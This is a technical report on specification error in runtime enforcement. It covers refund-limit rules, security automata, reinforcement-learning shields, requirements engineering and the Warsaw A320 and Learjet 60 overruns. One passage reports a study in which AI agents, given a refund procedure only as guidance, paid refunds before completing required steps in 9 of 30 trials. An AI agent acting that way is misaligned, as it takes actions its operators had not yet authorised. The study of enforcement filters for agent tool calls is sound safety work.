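# Specification error in runtime enforcement: when the constraint that is enforced is not the one that was meant

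## Specified constraints, intended constraints and runtime enforcement

Runtime enforcement holds a computer system to a rule while the system runs. A separate component, the enforcer, inspects each action before the system takes it and intervenes if the action would break the rule. Engineers use runtime enforcement when they cannot fully check the system beforehand, because it is too complex or because, as with an AI agent, nobody can predict everything it will do. The enforcer applies the rule as written, and specification error occurs when that rule differs from the one people intended.

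Suppose a company wants to require a manager's approval before any customer receives more than $500 in refunds in a day. An engineer gives the enforcer a simpler rule that blocks any single refund call above $500. On Monday, a customer gets a $300 refund in the morning and another in the afternoon. The enforcer allows both because each is under the limit, so the customer receives $600 without a manager's approval. On Tuesday, a manager telephones to approve a $600 refund owed to another customer, but the enforcer, which has worked as programmed on both days, blocks it.

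### The two constraints as sets

A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run of a system. In the refund example, one trace holds the refunds that one customer received in one day, together with any approval a manager gave. The specified constraint, written φ (the Greek letter phi), is the set of traces that the machine's rule allows. The intended constraint, written I, is the set of traces that the people responsible mean to allow. If the refunds in a trace are a₁, a₂, … aₙ dollars, then:

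- φ contains the trace when every single aᵢ is at most 500.
- I contains the trace when the sum a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ is at most 500, or when a manager approved the excess.

Every possible day falls into one of four regions.

| | The company means to allow it (inside I) | The company means to forbid it (outside I) |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule allows it (inside φ)** | One refund of $200 | Two refunds of $300, no approval |
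| **The rule blocks it (outside φ)** | One refund of $600, approved by telephone | One refund of $800, no approval |

Specification error is any difference between φ and I. A specification is too permissive when it allows some behaviour that the intended constraint forbids, such as the two refunds of $300. It is too strict when it forbids some behaviour that the intended constraint allows, such as the approved $600 refund. A rule can have both faults, as the refund rule does.

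The rule is too strict only because it ignores approvals. If a day's refunds add up to $500 or less, then each of them is $500 or less, so the rule never blocks refunds that the company would accept without approval. It is too permissive only because it ignores the running total. Changing the limit does not help. With a limit of $250 per call, three refunds of $250 still go through, and the enforcer now also blocks a single unapproved refund of $400 that the company would accept.

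The same vocabulary fits ordinary programs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, with −1 as the answer when the number is absent. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the right answer is position 1, counting from zero. A specification that requires only some position holding a 20 is too permissive, because it also accepts position 3. A specification that never accepts −1 is too strict, because it rejects the correct answer whenever the number is missing. A checker may certify a wrong program under the permissive specification and reject a correct one under the strict specification. In an enforcer, the second kind of error is also easier to notice, because a wrongly blocked refund prompts a complaint from the manager, while a wrongly allowed one looks like any other refund.

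Some specification errors are deliberate. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a textbook chapter on software testing, describe replacing a property that is hard to check with a simpler one that implies it. Programmers want every variable to have a value before the program uses it, but no compiler can decide that exactly in all cases. Java therefore requires that a variable receive a value on every path through the code, including paths that the program can never take. This rule rejects some harmless programs but lets no harmful ones through. The refund rule gets the implication backwards, because keeping each call under $500 is necessary but not sufficient for keeping the total under $500 on a day without approval.

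φ and I are also very different kinds of object. Anyone can read φ, and a machine can evaluate it. I has no such text. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that the only authority on whether a specification is correct is the user. His example is a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person expects 1, 2, 3, 4, and another, who wanted every repeated number gone, expects 1, 3, 4. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, define the intended set for an ambiguous text as the reading the user has in mind, and accept that no program can compare a formula with it directly.

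Treating I as a sharply bounded set is a useful idealisation. The company may never have considered whether a manager who approved $600 also approved $610, or whether the day ends at midnight in the customer's time zone. Intentions also change over time. In *The Role of Independent V&V in Upstream Software Development Processes*, a paper from NASA's software assurance facility, Easterbrook (1996) objects to the textbook assumption that a customer's needs stay fixed during a project, and notes that new software itself changes what people want. A rule that once matched I can therefore become wrong even if nobody edits it.

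### What an enforcer does

An enforcer is a component that watches a running system and blocks, alters or replaces actions that would break φ. For example, the interlock in a microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens. On many fly-by-wire airliners, flight-envelope protection limits the pilot's commands to keep the wing below the angle at which it would stall, even when the pilot pulls hard on the stick. An access-control check in an operating system blocks an account from opening a file without permission.

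Each of these depends on a predicate, a yes-or-no test that the enforcer computes from data it can observe. The oven tests the position of a door switch, the aircraft tests sensor readings, and the operating system tests an account name. None of these is quite what people care about. The owner of a file wants to keep certain people out, but an intruder with a stolen password passes the account-name test.

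The newest common kind of runtime enforcement is a filter on an AI agent's tool calls. An agent built on a language model acts by sending structured requests to other software, such as a request to pay a refund, and the filter checks each request before it is executed. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a commercial version from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which a gateway intercepts every agent action that passes through it and evaluates the action outside the agent's own code. The filter therefore works the same way however the agent was built. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical treatment of such filters, starts from the fact that a filter cannot reverse a payment once it is made, so it must decide beforehand.

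The test can be very small. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) builds its filter from short Python predicates over a call's arguments and the state of a database. Other filters use more information. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a filter of the same name, written in the proof language Lean, which treats each call as a change of state. Its verdict may depend on backend records, earlier actions, what the user has seen, a prior authorisation, and whether the agent has already attempted the operation. The $500 rule leaves out two of these, earlier actions and prior authorisation.

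*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compares giving agents a procedure as guidance with enforcing it at runtime. The procedure required agents to open a ticket, offer an extension and offer a service credit before paying any refund. In the simplest set-up, with the procedure supplied only as guidance, agents paid a refund too early in 9 of 30 trials. With a guard that refused refunds until all three calls had occurred, they did so in 0 of 30. The guard blocked a refund in eight trials, and in six of them the agent then completed the missing steps and paid the refund. This is good evidence that the guard enforced its rule, but the rule covers only the order of calls, so an agent could satisfy it with an offer that no customer would take seriously.

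Even a one-line rule can fail to match its stated requirement. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which documents the language for writing rules in Amazon's product, gives an example in which refunds must be "limited to $500 or less". The policy printed beneath it permits a refund when the amount is less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 is blocked even though it meets the requirement. In a tutorial for the same product, AWS describes a nearly identical policy as covering amounts "less than $500", which matches the code. The discrepancy involves a trivial amount of money, but it appears in a teaching example where the requirement and the rule are a few lines apart.

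*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) formally defines an enforcer as one whose output satisfies φ at every moment and which leaves the system alone whenever it already behaves safely. Neither condition refers to the intended constraint, I.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long used the terms verification and validation for this division. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification, or the finished system, serves the purpose people had. In 1984 Barry Boehm phrased verification as the question "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?" GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats both questions.

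According to Pezzè and Young, verification compares two descriptions, such as a design and a program, while validation compares a description with actual needs. A precise specification should leave no room for dispute about the result of verification, but validation requires human judgment and involves misunderstanding and disagreement. Easterbrook adds that software can pass exhaustive tests against its requirements and still be defective if the requirements were wrong.

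Runtime enforcement is a form of verification, since the enforcer compares an action with φ, both in machine-readable form. Lahiri also classes runtime checks as verification, alongside testing and proof. Tests cover a finite number of inputs, proofs cover all possible inputs, and runtime checks cover every execution that actually takes place. An enforcer goes further than a check because it also prevents the violation it finds. But a stronger method of verification is still not validation. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about mathematical proof, which establishes that a program satisfies its specification but not that the specification captures what its author meant.

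The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* reports that practitioners no longer try to sort their activities into verification and validation, and Easterbrook agrees that the difference is unimportant for practical purposes. Ignoring it is reasonable for a review team that reads requirements and code together and can raise either kind of problem, but less reasonable for an enforcer, which automates verification and does no validation.

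### "Sound" and "complete"

Much of the research on specifications uses the words *sound* and *complete* for the properties described above. Different authors attach them to opposite properties.

Researchers use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses when they describe a specification that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Dai and colleagues call such a specification complete but unsound, while Lahiri calls it sound but incomplete. In Dai and colleagues' example, the task asks for the largest position at which a list steps downwards, or −1 if there is none, and the faulty specification also accepts −1 when such a position exists. In Lahiri's example, the task asks for the elements two lists have in common, and an empty answer always satisfies the faulty specification. Agarwal and colleagues use the terms as Dai and colleagues do, while *Certified Program Synthesis with a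 Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) uses them as Lahiri does.

| Property of the specification | Agarwal and colleagues; Dai and colleagues | Lahiri; *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* |
|---|---|---|
| Allows nothing that people meant to forbid (φ lies inside I) | Sound | Complete |
| Forbids nothing that people meant to allow (I lies inside φ) | Complete | Sound |

Both usages are legitimate. A specification viewed as a gate is sound if it admits only what it should, and one viewed as a statement about correct behaviour is sound if it is true of every correct case. Pezzè and Young warned in 2008 that software engineers did not use "sound" consistently, and work on enforcement has since added another meaning. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, an enforcer is sound if its output satisfies φ. An enforcer can be sound in that sense and still apply the $500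 rule with both of its faults. From here on, this report uses "too permissive" and "too strict" in place of both words, because these terms are not ambiguous in this way.

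## What an enforcer can guarantee

An enforcer has to keep the system's output inside φ, which is the enforcement guarantee, and leave compliant behaviour alone, which researchers call transparency. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, state both for a system that attempts a trace σ and an enforcer that lets out a trace τ:

- Enforcement guarantee: τ ∈ φ, for every σ.
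- Transparency: if σ ∈ φ, then τ is equivalent to σ.

What counts as equivalent depends on the system, but a rule may never allow one of two equivalent traces and forbid the other.

Each requirement is easy to meet without the other. An enforcer that blocks every action always satisfies φ, provided φ allows the system to do nothing, and an enforcer that never intervenes is transparent. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, express the two requirements as inclusions: the set of traces the enforcer accepts lies inside φ, and φ lies inside that set. An enforcer that meets both therefore accepts exactly φ, including any mistakes in it. In the refund example, it has to let both $300 refunds through. Stopping the second would do what the company wanted but violate transparency.

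### Halting before the first violation

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules an enforcer can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate the program when the next step would break the rule. He modelled such enforcers as security automata. A security automaton has states and transitions between them, and each transition is labelled with a predicate on the program's next step. Before every step, the enforcer looks for a transition out of the current state whose predicate is true of that step. If it finds one, the program takes the step and the automaton changes state; otherwise, the enforcer terminates the program.

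Schneider's first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the first state every step is acceptable, and a FileRead step moves the automaton to the second. The second state has only one transition, labeled "not Send", which leads back to that state. If a program reads a file and then tries to send a message, the automaton has no transition for that step, so the enforcer terminates the program before the message leaves.

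This kind of enforcer observes a single execution, and only up to the present step. Schneider derives three conditions from this that a rule must meet to be enforceable. Whether an execution complies must depend on that execution alone, not on what else the program might have done. An execution that breaks the rule must not become acceptable through later steps, because the program could stop before taking them. Every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, a technical term meaning roughly that some bad thing never happens, whether or not it concerns anyone's safety.

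Ligatti and colleagues proved a near converse. A halting enforcer can enforce any safety property if a computer can decide whether a finite trace complies and the property allows the program to do nothing. The only safety property that doesn't allow the program to do nothing is the one that forbids every trace, including the empty one.

The proof assumes that the enforcer can prevent any step, but it cannot stop a clock. Basin and colleagues therefore separate the actions that an enforcer controls from those it can only observe, and compare two rules. One forbids any login for three time units after a failure. An enforcer can enforce this rule because it can observe the failure, count clock ticks and block logins until enough have passed. The other rule requires the system to answer every request within three time units. Such a deadline is a safety property, but a halting enforcer cannot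 enforce it. If three ticks pass without an answer, the rule still holds and the enforcer has no ground to intervene. The fourth tick then breaks the rule, and the enforcer cannot prevent that tick.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues also studied a more capable enforcer, the edit automaton, which can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions it did not attempt. The automaton can therefore suppress a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had succeeded, then insert them all once the series complies with the rule.

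A rule that every withdrawal from one account must come with a matching deposit in another is not a safety property, because a trace that ends just after the withdrawal breaks the rule and the deposit repairs it. A halting enforcer would have to block the withdrawal, which would also block legitimate transfers. An edit automaton holds the withdrawal until the program attempts the deposit and then releases both, so no money moves if the program never attempts the deposit.

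The rules that an edit automaton can enforce in this way are called renewal properties. An infinite trace satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes satisfy it. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is any rule built from complete transactions. The requirement that a program eventually close every resource it opens is not a renewal property, because a program could go on forever opening each new resource before closing the previous one. Every resource is eventually closed, but after the first opening at least one is always open, so the enforcer never reaches a point at which it could release what it has held back.

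There are practical limits too. An enforcer cannot hold back an email until the reply arrives, or any other action whose effect the program needs before continuing. It also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

Charafeddine, El-Harake and colleagues (2014), in *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems*, sort rules by the number of steps for which a system may deviate from them, and show that safety properties need only one. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, addresses the difficulty that anyone writing an edit automaton must decide both what to enforce and how. He has a person write a logical formula, from which an algorithm generates the enforcer. Some formulas have no correct enforcer, so he identifies a part of the logic for which suppression is enough, and proves that the generated enforcers meet both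 requirements. The proof takes the formula as given, so it does not show that the formula expresses what its writer meant.

### Enforceable substitutes

An enforcer cannot check some of the things people most want from a secure system on a trace, so engineers enforce something similar instead. Three of Schneider's examples show what can go wrong.

| What people want | Why a halting enforcer cannot enforce it | What it can enforce instead | How the substitute can fail |
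|---|---|---|---|
| The program leaks no private information | A leak depends on what the program would have done with other data | No message after a file read | It blocks harmless messages and misses any channel that the Send predicate omits |
| Nobody waits for a resource for ever | Any wait so far could still end | Nobody waits longer than a set number of execution steps | Stopping the whole system satisfies the rule |
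| Customers who pay receive the service | Any delay so far could still end in service | After payment, the provider does nothing except serve | The provider can take the money and stop |

The first substitute for availability limited the wait in seconds. This is a safety property, but an enforcer can't guarantee it by halting the system, because time keeps passing after the system stops. A second version counts execution steps instead, and is enforceable because a halted system takes no further steps. The enforcer can therefore satisfy the rule by halting the system before it reaches the limit, even though this makes the system unavailable.

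Schneider points out that mechanisms said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule, one that guarantees no such flow occurs. Like the Java rule about unassigned variables, this rule is too strict on purpose, and it lets no violation through if its predicates cover every channel. The payment rule, by contrast, is too permissive. It limits what the provider may do after payment, which is only part of ensuring that the customer gets served, and an enforcer that can only halt execution cannot ensure the rest.

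### Shields for learning systems

Halting is a poor response for a machine that has to keep working, and it can come too late. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. An enforcer for physical systems therefore has to predict what will happen, which requires a model of the world.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct such enforcers for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. They call the enforcer a shield. It either gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step or replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one. An algorithm computes the shield before learning begins:

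1. **The specification automaton.** An engineer writes φ as a safety property, and the algorithm turns it into an automaton that reads each observation and action. The automaton stays in safe states as long as φ holds.
2. **The abstraction.** A second automaton describes, in simplified form, how the environment can respond to each action. It may include responses that never happen, but it must not omit any that can.
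3. **The safety game.** The algorithm combines the two automata into a game. Each game state is a pair of one specification state and one abstraction state. The environment moves by choosing the next observation, and the system moves by choosing an action. The system wins if it stays in safe states for ever.
4. **The winning region.** The algorithm finds all states from which the system can win no matter what the environment does. The standard method begins with all the safe states and removes any state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system no action leading back into the set. It repeats this until nothing more drops out. The set that is left, W, is the winning region.
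5. **The permitted actions.** In each state, after each observation, the shield permits the actions that lead to a state in W.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and none when it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry, which they write as a level above 0 and below 100 at all times. The game for this small problem has 602 states.

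The resulting shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Nobody wrote that number into φ, but it is easy to check by hand. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so a tank at level L reaches L + 6. For whole litres, staying below 100 requires

L + 3 × 2 ≤ 99, so L ≤ 93.

The lower limit follows in the same way. Once the valve closes, it must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain. Staying above 0 requires L − 3 ≥ 1, so the shield lets the valve close only at 4 litres or more.

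Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield ensures that every run satisfies φ, whatever the agent has learned, and always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice can rule out.

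### Where the theorem depends on the abstraction

Suppose a plumber replaces the inlet pipe and the tank now fills at 3 litres a second. The shield still permits the agent to open the valve at 93 litres. If the agent does so and nobody is drawing water, three seconds of inflow brings the total to 102 litres, and the 100-litre tank overflows.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the game counts a state as safe if the specification automaton is in a safe state *or* if the abstraction has already failed, meaning that the environment has done something the abstraction excludes. Without the second condition, the system would have to win against environments that cannot exist. In their water tank game, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the states of failed abstraction into a single "paradise state", from which the system always wins. When the level jumps by 3 litres in a second, the game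 enters this state, and the overflow that follows counts as a victory. The shield permits any action that leads to a winning state, and every action from the paradise state does, so the shield no longer restricts the agent once the abstraction has failed.

Proofs about continuous motion have the same structure. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, consider a train that has to stop before a given point on the track. Their basic theorem has the form

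Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe.

If the train starts in an acceptable state (Init), then however often the controller acts (Ctrl) and the train moves (Plant), the train stays short of the point (Safe). Plant contains the equations of motion, in which the train accelerates or brakes exactly as the controller commands. When the controller brakes at a rate B, a train moving at speed v stops in a distance of v²/2B. At 40 metres per second with an assumed braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, that is 800 metres. If wet rails reduce the real rate to 0.8, the train needs 1,000 metres, and a shield that brakes at the last permitted moment lets it overrun the point by 200 metres.

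Researchers have weakened this dependence in several ways. Feng and colleagues let the shield start with loose bounds on unknown quantities and tighten them as measurements come in, so it can permit more actions over time. In one version, they assume only that the actual acceleration is a linear function of the commanded one and that the measurement noise is normally distributed. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that the usual requirement, knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, is "seldom met in practice". They use data to estimate a set of models that contains the true one with a stated confidence, and build a shield that works for the worst model in the set. The agent then satisfies φ with at least a chosen probability, with that same confidence. In their experiments, shields built on a single best estimate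 could allow safety violations.

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without a model and learn an approximate one while the agent trains. Their shield significantly reduces the number of undesired events but does not rule them out. All three approaches improve the abstraction but take φ as given.

### From φ to I

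The owner of the tank wants to know whether it will behave as intended. The full argument for that conclusion goes as follows.

1. The shield works as designed and controls every action.
2. The environment does only what the abstraction allows.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, every trace lies in φ. This is the theorem.
4. Every trace in φ lies in I, or φ ⊆ I.
5. Therefore every trace lies in I.

Without premise 4, we can conclude only that every trace lies in φ. No step of the proof establishes premise 4, because the algorithm works only from a specification automaton and an abstraction, and the intended constraint is not among its inputs.

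Suppose the heating element burns out unless the tank holds at least 10 litres. The owner knows this and assumed the engineer did too. The rule only requires the level to stay above 0, so the shield lets the valve close at 4 litres and the level fall to 1. The element burns out even though the pipe is the original one, the abstraction is accurate, and the theorem applies.

The theorem does not depend on the content of φ, as two extreme rules show. The first rule allows everything. Every state of its specification automaton is safe, so every state of the game is winning and the shield permits every action. The output always satisfies φ, so the theorem holds. The second rule requires the valve to stay closed forever. The algorithm produces a shield that permits only "close", and the tank runs dry even though the enforcement guarantee and transparency both hold.

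Synthesis can expose some specification errors by failing. If the engineer adds to the second rule that the tank must never run dry, the system has no winning strategy and somebody has to repair the specification. But this only catches rules that are impossible to satisfy in the modelled environment, so a wrong rule that can be satisfied will still be enforced.

Transparency has the same gap. It ensures that the enforcer passes everything in φ, but we can conclude that the enforcer never obstructs what people meant to allow only if the opposite inclusion, I ⊆ φ, also holds.

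Premise 4 is slightly stronger than necessary. φ can safely contain a trace outside I if that trace can never occur, such as one in which water flows uphill. Traces that φ wrongly allows also do no harm in practice if the agent never attempts them, as with an employee under the $500 rule who would never split a refund. But then the protection comes from the employee, and companies install enforcers because they cannot rely on the agent to behave well.

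Every proof rests on premises, as Schneider knew. He observes that the FileRead automaton captures the informal requirement only if the Send predicate covers every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. He recommends gaining confidence in a formal rule by deriving its consequences, trying it on scenarios or building a prototype, and he treats this work as separate from enforcement.

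An enforcer makes it easier to get assurance about the tank. Without a shield, someone would have to understand a learned controller. With one, they have to judge a rule with four conditions and a simple model of a tank, both of which a person can read. That alone makes an enforcer worth having. But they still need evidence that the rule and the model are right, and a stronger proof of enforcement doesn't provide any.

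### Is a wrong assumption a specification error?

An engineer might object that the fast inlet pipe and the burnt-out element are different kinds of failure. With the pipe, φ correctly forbade overflow, but the tank overflowed because the model of it was wrong. Only the burnt-out element shows a difference between φ and I, so only that failure is a specification error.

By the definitions used in this report, the engineer is correct. The theorem is still true and its proof has no gap, because it covers only tanks that fill at 2 litres a second or less. But the new pipe fills the tank faster than that, so the tank still overflows.

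The boundary between a modelling error and a specification error also depends on what the engineer writes down as the rule. Suppose she skips the synthesis, works out the limit of 93 by hand, and gives a simple enforcer the rule "do not open the valve above 93 litres". The assumption about the inflow is now part of φ. At an inflow of 3 litres a second the limit should be 90, so the rule is too permissive and allows openings that end in an overflow. The same wrong number is now a specification error instead of a modelling error. Errors involving Schneider's Send predicate are just as hard to classify. If a program can pass on what it has read through a channel that the predicate does not cover, one engineer will say that the rule defines sending wrongly, and another will say that the rule is fine but rests on a false assumption about how messages leave the program.

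The distinction does help in finding a remedy. Anyone can test an assumption about the inflow by measuring the flow through the pipe. A system can also test such an assumption while running, as Feng and colleagues do with the train's acceleration, and an engineer could make the shield raise an alarm when the game enters paradise. But more accurate measurements of the tank would only have confirmed that the water level stayed above 0, as the rule specified. To learn that it should have stayed above 10, the engineer had to ask the owner.

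## How the two constraints come apart, with four accidents

The engineer's water tank failed in two ways. A new pipe made her model of the tank false, and her rule ignored the heating element because the owner had never mentioned it. In the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a framework that covers both failures. It separates three things: what people want to be true of the world, what the machine does, and what is true of the world whatever the machine does.

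### The requirement, the specification and the world

Jackson and Zave set out the framework in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), starting with a division between environment and machine. The University of Waterloo's course page *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from their paper, describes the environment as the portion of the real world relevant to the project, and the machine as the computer system that engineers will build and connect to it. The connection is limited. For example, a tank controller can read a level sensor and move a valve, but it has no other access to the water, the pipe or the heating element.

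The framework then needs three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, describes how people want the environment to be: the tank never overflows.
- The specification, S, describes what the machine does with the signals it can read and the actions it can take: the controller never opens the valve when the sensor reads above 93.
- The domain assumptions, D, describe how the environment behaves on its own: the sensor shows the true level, and no more than 2 litres flow in each second.

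The machine does its job if

S, D ⊨ R.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so R is true in every situation in which S and D are both true. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. If D is false, the formula does not guarantee R, even if the machine follows S exactly.

R refers only to the environment, not to the machine. Zave writes that for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". An airline, for example, wants its aircraft to stop on the runway. A computer opening a hydraulic valve when two switches close matters to it only as a means to that end.

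In the terms used so far, S is the specified constraint φ and D is the set of environment assumptions. R differs slightly from the intended constraint I, because R is what somebody has written down and I is what people mean. An error can therefore occur because D is false and S fails to achieve R, as with the fast inlet pipe, or because R fails to express I, as with the burnt-out element. An engineer can check the formula for the first kind of error, but the formula doesn't cover the second.

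An enforcer's S can refer only to what the machine reads and controls, so it can include "both shock absorbers are compressed" but not "the aircraft is on the ground". Every enforced rule about the world therefore depends on some statement in D that links a signal to a fact.

### Five sources of divergence

Five common errors, each in a different part of the formula, make φ diverge from I. Any of them could affect the company with the $500 refund limit.

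| Source | What goes wrong | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| A sensed stand-in for a state of the world | D links a signal to a fact, and the link sometimes fails | The enforcer checks an approval field, but the manager approves by telephone |
| A case nobody foresaw | R, S and D all leave it out | One customer holds two accounts |
| A changed setting | D was true when the engineer wrote it and has since become false | The company opens a branch in Japan, where the limit of 500 now applies to yen |
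| Ambiguous wording | R has several readings and S implements one | "In a day" means a calendar day to the manager and any 24 hours to the engineer |
| Aims that conflict | R combines aims that no S can satisfy in every case | The company wants fast refunds and no fraud |

Suppose people want to allow an action exactly when the world is in state W, but the machine can only read a signal M, which stands in for W. The requirement is "allowed if and only if W", the specification is "allowed if and only if M", and the specification achieves the requirement only if D contains "M if and only if W". That assumption fails if W can occur without M, which makes the rule too strict, or if M can occur without W, which makes it too permissive. Engineers can often make one of these failures rarer by moving a threshold, but this usually makes the other more common.

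Jackson and Zave's remedy for ambiguous wording was what *Terminology* calls a designation, an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the environment. For example, a designation could define "day" as the period from midnight to midnight at the company's head office. The 2025 survey *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* credits them with stressing that vague or abstract terms lead to misinterpretation. Designations reduce ambiguity but cannot remove it, because people write them in ordinary language too.

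### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. The accident killed two of the 70 people on board, a pilot and a passenger. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw.

An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect part of the engines' airflow forwards. Pilots need both as soon as they land, and neither should deploy fully in flight. The intended constraint was therefore to make them available only when the aircraft was on the ground.

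The second half of that constraint matters because a thrust reverser that deploys in flight can destroy the aircraft within seconds. In May 1991 one deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok. The crew lost control, the aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board died. A rule that waits too long after touchdown uses up runway, but designers who had to err in one direction had good reason to make the rule strict.

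The specified constraint used two signals. The reversers deployed only if the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers extended if both shock absorbers were compressed, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The crew could not override either condition.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the rule for the reversers works out as follows:

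- S: the reversers are available if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- D: both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft has landed.
- R: the reversers are available if and only if the aircraft has landed.

D is very reliable in one direction, because hardly anything in the air could put more than six tonnes on each leg. It failed in the other direction at Warsaw, where the aircraft was on the ground before both legs carried that load. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, so the crew flew about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also had a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots. They banked right to counter the crosswind and touched down on the right leg, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. At that speed the wings still carried much of the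 aircraft's 59 tonnes. The sensors did not register the left leg as down until nine seconds after touchdown, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the runway.

The protection held back the spoilers and reversers for those nine seconds. Raised spoilers would have put weight on the wheels, so holding them back also delayed meeting the protection's own condition. The pilot had tried the wheel brakes right after first contact, found they did not work, and asked his colleague for help. The brakes followed a separate rule, for which the commission gives two different wheel-speed thresholds. They began to work about four seconds after the left leg registered. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

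The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. Between the left leg's registered touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by about 1.92 metres per second every second. If it had slowed at that rate from its first contact, at 87.5 metres per second, it would have stopped after

770 + 87.5² / (2 × 1.92) ≈ 2,760 metres,

or 40 metres before the end. That margin is too small to prove that the delay caused the overrun, especially as wheels grip poorly while the wings still carry the weight. But it does suggest that the nine seconds mattered.

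The commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency means of using spoilers and reversers regardless of the criteria. Thomas (2018) reports in the teaching slides *A new approach to software safety using STPA* that Airbus later lowered the threshold from 6.3 tons to 2 tons. The official report, completed six months after the accident, does not mention this change.

This seems to have been a specification error. Thomas thinks the software "operated exactly as designed", and the official findings support him. No switch was broken, but φ blocked the devices while the aircraft was running along the runway, when people meant them to work.

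The designers chose the 6.3-tonne load as part of the rule, and the switches correctly reported whether the aircraft had reached it. One could still blame the sensing, on the grounds that "both legs on the ground" was a reasonable rule and a switch needing 6.3 tonnes was a poor way to detect it. The nose wheel was down six seconds before the left leg registered, and by then the wings were within a degree of level, so the left wheels may already have been touching lightly. More sensitive switches might have released the devices earlier under the same wording. But it would be hard to match I, the intended constraint, with any rule that treated a lightly loaded aircraft as airborne.

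The commission gave most weight to the crew's decision to continue a landing they could have abandoned. On this view, the rule was adequate for any landing within the aircraft's limits, and the pilots exceeded those limits. That fairly explains the accident but is a weak defence of the rule, because pilots need the braking devices most when they have misjudged a landing. The case is best described as a specification error. The rule enforced a stand-in for the condition its designers meant, and they had deliberately made the rule strict to avoid the opposite danger.

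### A similar rule with damaged sensors

The Learjet 60 had a similar rule. Its reversers could deploy and stay deployed only while squat switches, sensors on the main landing gear, signalled that the aircraft was on the ground. On 19 September 2008 the tyres of a Learjet 60 burst during take-off from Columbia, South Carolina, and the captain tried to stop. Four of the six people on board died.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010), the reversers opened as commanded. Pieces of tyre then damaged the sensors or their wiring, the system switched to "air mode", and the reversers closed. The cockpit levers were still set to full reverse thrust, but the engine computers, now in their forward-thrust setting, treated this as a request for nearly full take-off power. The aircraft accelerated towards the end of the runway with about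 2,500 feet left, and no warning light indicated the cause to the crew.

Unlike at Warsaw, the sensors did fail here. But engineers had also designed the reversers to close when almost any sensor signal was lost, so that no fault could leave one open in flight. Learjet and the US aviation regulator defended this choice by arguing that a pilot with an open reverser must work out which engine is affected, and that pilots in such emergencies have often shut down the wrong one.

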